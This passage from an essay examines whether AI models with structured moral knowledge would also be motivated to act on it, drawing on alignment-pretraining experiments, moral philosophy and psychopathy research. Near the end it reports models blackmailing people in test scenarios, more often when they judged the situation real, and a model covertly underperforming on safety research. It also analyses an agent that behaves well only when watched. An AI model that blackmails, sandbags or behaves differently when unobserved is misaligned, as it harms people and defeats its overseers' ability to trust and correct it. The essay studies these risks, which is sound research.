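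These explanations make different predictions about narrower damage. If a developer trained an AI to ignore consent in medical cases, and the AI had a structured model of morality, it should also misjudge burglary, where consent matters too, but still judge correctly that it is wrong to break a promise for fun. A bad persona or a general push towards bad answers should affect its judgments of both burglary and promise-breaking. The trivia and code experiments don't test this.

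The persona explanation is also compatible with moral competence, because an actor who plays a wise judge convincingly in a new case has to know something about justice. If later training mostly selects a character, much of that character's moral knowledge must come from the text used in earlier training, so some researchers have tried to change that earlier stage.

### Shaping a model during pretraining

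Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's, and the documents explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

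The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 situations that an AI might face. Only some of these situations had matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action.

| What the model read | Matching documents | No matching documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
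| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the good examples carried over fully to questions without matching documents, while the effect of the bad examples did not carry over at all. All four models then had the same further training, including preference fine-tuning, but a difference remained. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read ordinary text chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model that had read about well-behaved AIs.

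Character explains the result more easily than structure does, because every added document was about how AIs behave. The models may have learned that an AI does not resist shutdown without learning anything about the resident and the burglar. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also found that the good documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

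OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same kind of documents on a stronger model, similar in size to o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then had reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and related questions, with no safety training.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On most tests in ordinary conversation, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent for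 a model, whichever way the AI in the story behaves, which would mean that the lesson that carried over was not a moral one.

Several differences could explain the contrast with Kutasov and colleagues' success. Their documents described a whole character and its reasons, while OpenAI's came from a single set of fictional scenarios. Their models also later received safety training, which may have built on what the models learned from the documents. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may affect other developers' models differently and may become less effective as models grow more capable.

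A more ambitious idea is to teach morality in stages during pretraining. A model would first see simple cases of harm, trust and deception, then the same patterns in many different settings, and then cases in which they conflict. The available evidence is only about timing. In January 2026, Sam, Goyal and colleagues reported an experiment that kept the safety material the same and varied when a model saw it. Introducing the material after 20 to 60 per cent of pretraining often made good behaviour hardest to undo later. However, Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents in the final 1 per cent. After the same further training, that model chose the bad action 15 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the model that had read such documents throughout. Teaching morality in stages may be worthwhile, but these results don't yet give a strong reason to do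 it.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments gives one model structured moral priors and another an equal amount of preference data, then tests both on the same unfamiliar cases. Hwang and colleagues came closest in their work on robots, where they compared training with and without reasons by testing on the same changed scenes. A moral version would also have to separate the effect of structure from the effects of character and variety.

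An experiment could start with four copies of the same base model, each given the same total amount of training text and computing time. Half of each copy's training would use the same comparisons, including many about people who have a right to enter and need a key, and the other half would differ from copy to copy.

| Copy | Second half of the training |
| --- | --- |
| Preferences | More comparisons of the same kind |
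| Structure | Cases that spell out goals, beliefs, rights, consent and harm |
| Character | Stories about a well-behaved AI, without its reasons |
| Variety | Text on many subjects, with little moral content |

The second half should contain no burglars at locked doors, or the structure copy could learn the answer directly. The researchers would then change the cases. Some changes should reverse the verdict, such as making the man a burglar, and then having him locked out of his own flat. Others should not affect it, such as rewording the case or renaming the AI. The hardest cases would replace the key with something unfamiliar, like a password or a medical record. To avoid disputes about the right answers, the test could use cases on which the main moral theories agree.

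If all four copies were right about 90 per cent of familiar cases, but the structure copy scored 80 per cent on the changed ones and the others scored 60, that would strongly support premise 6. If the preferences copy also scored 80, training on more comparisons would be just as effective, and developers would have little reason to build in anything else. If only the character copy scored high, that would suggest that choosing the right persona matters more than teaching the parts of a moral judgement.

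Researchers would need to train each copy several times to rule out chance, which is feasible with fine-tuning but too expensive with full pretraining. Liu and colleagues carried out 460 single-value training runs on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

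## Whether a model that knows what is right will do it

If the structure copy judges unfamiliar cases better than the others in such an experiment, then according to premise 7 it will also act on its judgements. The comparison with physics gives little reason to expect this. An engineer and a vandal can understand equally well how towers fall, yet one wants the tower to stand and the other wants to knock it down. Similarly, a model of right and wrong may not determine what its owner wants.

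### Can a moral belief motivate by itself?

The Humean view, named after the philosopher David Hume, holds that a belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes this as probably still the dominant view. One argument for it is that beliefs and desires have different "directions of fit". A belief should match the world, so someone who believes that a door is locked should drop the belief when it swings open. A desire is for the world to match it, so someone who wants the door open can go on wanting this while it stays shut. If no single state of mind can do both jobs, then knowing that a burglar has no right to enter a house cannot by itself produce a wish to keep him out. Opponents reply that one state could do both if it concerned two different things. A good person's state of mind could be both a belief that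 the resident *ought* to be safe and a desire for the resident to be safe.

Internalists claim that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being at least slightly motivated to do it. Bromwich (2013) notes that this view is rooted in common sense but conflicts with everyday examples of people who seem to make such judgements without feeling motivated, such as psychopaths and people with depression. Motives tend to change when judgements do, which supports internalism. If a woman who protests outside abortion clinics becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, her friends will expect her to stop protesting. Externalists, who think the link between judgement and motivation depends on what a person happens to want, can explain this change by a general desire to do whatever is right. The philosopher Michael Smith objects that someone with only this desire would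 care about her friends merely because morality requires it, and he calls this a fetish. Externalists answer that a good person can have the general desire and also care about her friends directly.

AI developers face a similar choice. They could give an AI the single goal of doing whatever its moral model recommends, or train it to care directly about particular things, such as the resident's safety. With the single goal, any change to the model also changes the AI's conduct, whether the change corrects a mistake or comes from a clever argument that corrupts the model. Direct concerns would persist through both kinds of change, even when the AI needed the correction.

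Internalism and externalism make different predictions about artificial agents:

| Change to the agent | If sincere moral judgement always motivates | If motivation needs a separate desire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It learns that the man at the door is a burglar | It becomes less willing to hand over the key | It becomes less willing only if it already wants to respect the resident's rights |
| It was trained only to win a game, and now acquires a moral model | It becomes less willing to cheat | It becomes better at cheating without causing offence |
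| Developers remove its concern for others | It stops making sincere moral judgements | Its moral judgements stay the same |

Developers have to make sure that an AI is motivated to do what is right, whether or not internalism is true. An internalist would say that an AI which predicts moral verdicts but ignores them uses "wrong" only in an "inverted commas" sense, to mean what people call wrong. A criminal who tells a judge that he knows he did wrong, in the hope of a shorter sentence, may use the word in the same way. If internalism is true, premise 7 is true, but premise 5 is harder to satisfy, because an AI needs the right motives before it counts as having a moral model.

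### People who seem to know but not care

Psychopathy is the standard real-life example of moral knowledge without moral motivation. It is a cluster of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of guilt. If people with these traits can tell right from wrong as well as anyone else, premise 7 is false for at least some people.

Much of the research uses a task that the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed for children. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, a participant hears about a wrong, such as one child hitting another or a pupil talking without raising her hand. The experimenter asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened somewhere else. Even young children usually say that talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting would still be wrong.

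In 1995, the psychologist Robert Blair reported that psychopathic patients often failed this task. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, points out that the result came from ten men in a secure institution, only six of whom failed. Unexpectedly, those who failed tended to treat even conventional rules as ones that no authority could lift, according to Neil Levy's *Psychopaths and blame*. Sackris suggests that men in their position had good reason to appear especially moral.

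In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 offenders a forced-choice version of the task, which made such strategic answers harder to give. Offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance, but IQ and some individual traits did.

People high in psychopathy differ only slightly from others on other tests of moral judgement. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of 4,376 people. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas like Footbridge and of 0.10 with less mature moral reasoning. Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation between people. It also may not reflect ignorance of what is right, because the unusual choice was most often to harm one person to save several, which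 a utilitarian would defend.

The wording of the question may also matter. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues asked 102 students both whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they *would* harm one person to save others, but no more likely to call it acceptable. A gap between knowledge and motivation should produce this pattern, though the choices were hypothetical and the participants were students. But another study, reviewed in *Beyond Trolleyology*, suggests that people high in psychopathy differ from other people both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. It asked some participants what they themselves found acceptable and others what society would accept.

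The claim that psychopaths don't care about others is less secure than it sounds. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review by Larsen and colleagues of 66 studies that tested empathy in people assessed for psychopathy. Of 1,672 reported effects, 89 per cent were not statistically significant, and the share was about as high in the studies best able to detect a difference. Psychopathy is therefore good evidence that people can do serious wrong without being ignorant of morality, but a poor example of complete moral knowledge with no concern at all.

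Some patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, at the front of the brain, are a closer match for a model that knows what is right but doesn't do it. The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that they reason about morality at a normal level and judge everyday situations well, yet often fail to act on what they say. They also lack the usual bodily response to emotionally charged pictures. Critics reply that these patients may have lost the moral concepts themselves, or may be motivated but unable to act consistently.

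### An agent that only wants to look good

An imaginary agent makes a cleaner case than any patient. Suppose that an AI controls the keys to a building and predicts moral verdicts perfectly, but uses them only to avoid disapproval. It chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$U(a) = g(a) - p\,c\,m(a)$$

where $g(a)$ is what the agent gains, $m(a)$ is 1 if the act is wrong and 0 if it is not, $p$ is the chance that somebody finds out, and $c$ is the cost of being caught. If a burglar offers a bribe worth 5 and being caught costs 100, the agent refuses him whenever the chance of discovery is above 5 per cent. In a test, where somebody checks every action, it behaves perfectly.

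The agent's verdicts may well show moral competence, since they depend on who lives in the building. But its good conduct is only moral performance, because it turns the burglar away for fear of being caught. A better moral model would not help, because the agent would use it to judge more accurately which acts to hide and which excuses people will accept.

### Understanding human values without sharing them

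AI safety researchers have long worried about a system that knows what is right but doesn't do it. In a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, Rob Bensinger responded to people who thought a superintelligent AI would be too clever to misunderstand its makers. He agreed that it would understand them, but argued that they have to set its goals before it becomes that clever, and that understanding them later wouldn't necessarily make it want what they want.

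The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) contrasts it with an older tradition. Socrates thought that nobody does wrong knowingly, and some modern philosophers hold that moral reasons move any rational agent who becomes aware of them. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover what is right and be drawn to it. Stuart Armstrong, who defends the thesis, mocks this hope by asking how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

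The thesis allows that more capable models may behave better in practice. Myers and Everett note that they often do, but attribute this to deliberate safety training. In nine studies with nearly 4,000 people, they found that people tend to expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral. Participants took intelligence as a sign that an AI both knows what is right and wants to do it, and their belief that it wants to do right better predicted their trust. People are therefore right to look for this motivation in an AI, but intelligence is weak evidence of it.

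Language models change part of Bensinger's argument because they learn moral categories from text before developers train them to behave in any particular way. Developers can therefore try to attach a model's goals to a concept of goodness it already has, instead of having to define goodness from scratch. This makes the problem easier, but how to attach the goals is still an open question.

### Pointing a goal at a learned concept

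John Wentworth called this "the pointers problem" in a 2020 essay. People care about things in their models of the world, such as whether a friend is really happy, and these may not correspond to anything a sensor can measure. To give an AI the same goal, a developer must find the matching concept inside the AI's own model, if there is one, and make the AI pursue what the concept refers to.

For the man at the door, the concept might be "the resident has agreed to this". A developer could train a probe to detect it and reward the AI for plans in which the probe reports agreement. But the probe may have learned to detect something close to agreement, such as the absence of complaints. Liga and colleagues found that the direction that made small models *call* a matter moral was a poor guide to how they judged it, which shows how easily this can happen. The concept may also move or change as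 the AI learns more, and the probe will then measure the wrong thing.

Even a very accurate probe can fail when an AI searches for plans that satisfy it. Suppose that the probe wrongly reports agreement for one bad plan in every thousand, independently of the others. An AI that considers $n$ bad plans will find at least one such error with probability

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

The chance that the probe misreads at least one plan is about 1 per cent for ten plans and more than 99 per cent for 5,000. If deceiving the resident is easier than persuading him, a powerful planner will tend to choose a plan that the probe has misread. An ordinary reward model has the same weakness. Moving the target into the AI's world model improves what the score measures, but a search through enough plans can still exploit the score's errors.

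### What should "core priors" mean?

Evolution faced a similar problem, because it had to produce people who care about friends, fairness and reputation without any information about where a particular brain would store those concepts. In *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022), Alex Turner argues that genes probably can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death and triggers fear, because the concept of death is unlikely to form in exactly the same place in everyone. Researchers have great difficulty finding the concept of a tree even in a trained network they can inspect, and genes are set before the brain has learned anything. Turner concludes that genes must work indirectly, through simple signals such as pain, warmth and sweetness, and that people develop more complex values by learning from them.

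The argument has exceptions. Newly hatched chicks follow moving objects with hardly any experience, and most people's brains process faces in roughly the same region, so genes can sometimes rely on a predictable location. The argument is stronger for concepts such as consent, which depend on language and custom.

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns its model of the world from scratch and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies drives. He thinks people are born with social drives, such as compassion, spite and the wish to be admired, much more than with social knowledge. An AI that had the learning part but not these drives could learn to understand people very well and still be indifferent to them. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work out how the human drives operate, so that developers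 can decide which ones to build in.

Byrnes's account fits poorly with Spelke's, in which infants start with some knowledge of objects and agents. It fits better with the findings on helping, because if infants do like helpers without expecting help, that liking resembles a drive more than a belief.

The term "core priors" covers two things that a designer should keep separate. Some priors guide what a learner believes, such as the expectation that goals explain actions, and others affect what it cares about. The proposal mostly calls for the first kind, but premise 7 depends on the second. Copying all human drives would be unwise, since they include spite and favouritism. They also include the wish to be admired, which is a particular problem for the proposal because it is a built-in desire for approval.

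### Do agents keep doing right when it costs them?

If a volunteer stops coming to a charity as soon as the person he wants to impress has left, he was probably not there for the charity. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a test for artificial agents. A morally motivated agent should keep helping even as it has to give up more to do so, but it should still avoid needless sacrifices in morally neutral tasks. Without the second condition, an agent that ignores sacrifices altogether would pass the test.

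They built a simple game with two agents. The tall one can eat any fruit and reach all of it. The short one can digest only yellow fruit, cannot reach the trees and often drops what it picks, so it needs help. As the researchers widened a desert between the yellow and red fruit, helping took the tall agent further out of its way. Its reward was

$$r' = r_{\text{tall}} - \beta \max(\tilde r_{\text{tall}} - \tilde r_{\text{short}},\, 0)$$

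where $r_{\text{tall}}$ is what it gets from eating, the terms with a tilde are running totals in which older rewards gradually fade, and $\beta$ sets how much it minds being better off than its partner. If it is ahead by 4, an agent with $\beta = 0.75$ loses 3 points and one with $\beta = 0.25$ loses 1.

All three tall agents helped less as the desert grew. The agent with $\beta = 0.75$ consistently helped more than the one with $\beta = 0.5$, and the one with $\beta = 0.25$ stopped helping once it required a larger sacrifice. The agents learned by the same method in the same world, so their different rewards most likely explain their different behavior. The least concerned agent may also have learned less about how to help, because it had less incentive to.

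Mao and colleagues did not run the neutral half of their test, and they draw no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition. The penalty is also an imperfect stand-in for concern, since the tall agent could shrink the gap by eating less without feeding anybody. These were small networks in a toy world, and the experiment is mainly useful today as a design for testing stronger systems.

Language models can say what they think is right, so researchers can compare their words with their actions. Lazar separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and observes that either can exist without the other. His laboratory has mostly studied the ability. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Shen, Clark and Mitra asked models how much they agreed with various values in different countries and settings, then had them choose between actions that expressed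 or opposed those values. The choices often did not match the stated values. But choosing an action from a list is still a kind of statement, so this is partly another test of whether a model's statements are consistent with each other.

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments gave models something closer to a real opportunity by providing email accounts they could use. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat anyway. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 7 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. A model's statements about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour, but an agent concerned with appearances would produce the same difference. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra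 model did poorer work on some safety research without saying so, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. This suggests that moral assessment can affect conduct in ways developers do not want.

### A moral model with a separate motive

The natural response is a mixed design, in which a structured model works out what matters and a separate training signal makes the agent act on it. In simple form, the agent would choose the action with the highest value of

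$$T(a) - k\,W(a)$$

where $T(a)$ is how well the action serves its task, $W(a)$ is how wrong the action is according to the moral model, and $k$ is how much the agent cares. If letting a man in is worth 5 to the task and $W$ is 1 because he is a burglar, the agent refuses only if $k$ is greater than 5. With any fixed $k$, a large enough gain will outweigh any wrong, so developers would need to rule out some acts altogether.

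A moral model cannot set $k$, so the motive has to come from training. One option is to have people rate the agent's conduct, but that brings back preference fine-tuning and, as before, leaves two explanations that fit the same behavior. An agent that wants to do what its moral model recommends and one that wants raters to approve will act identically wherever the raters see everything and judge correctly, so more ratings of such cases cannot show which motive the agent has.

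Developers could instead reward the agent for following its own moral model, which would remove raters from this step. But the agent might then learn to distort the model in its own favor, as people do when they find a wallet and persuade themselves that its owner is rich. An agent that gains from opening the door might come to believe that the man outside probably lives there. To prevent this, developers could train the moral model only on evidence about cases and keep it fixed while the agent learns to act. The agent would still look for cases the model gets wrong, as it does with any reward model, so people would have to keep checking and correcting the moral model.

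The mixed design therefore probably still needs preference training, but for a smaller job. Preference training usually has to teach a model both to recognise what is right and to do it. In the mixed design, the moral model already distinguishes residents from burglars, so raters don't need to cover every kind of visitor. Training on reasons could also help connect knowing what is right with doing it. The remaining ratings should focus on cases where doing right requires a sacrifice and the agent has reason to think nobody will check, because those are the only cases where wanting to be good and wanting to look good lead to different actions. Such cases become harder to construct as models get better at recognising tests.
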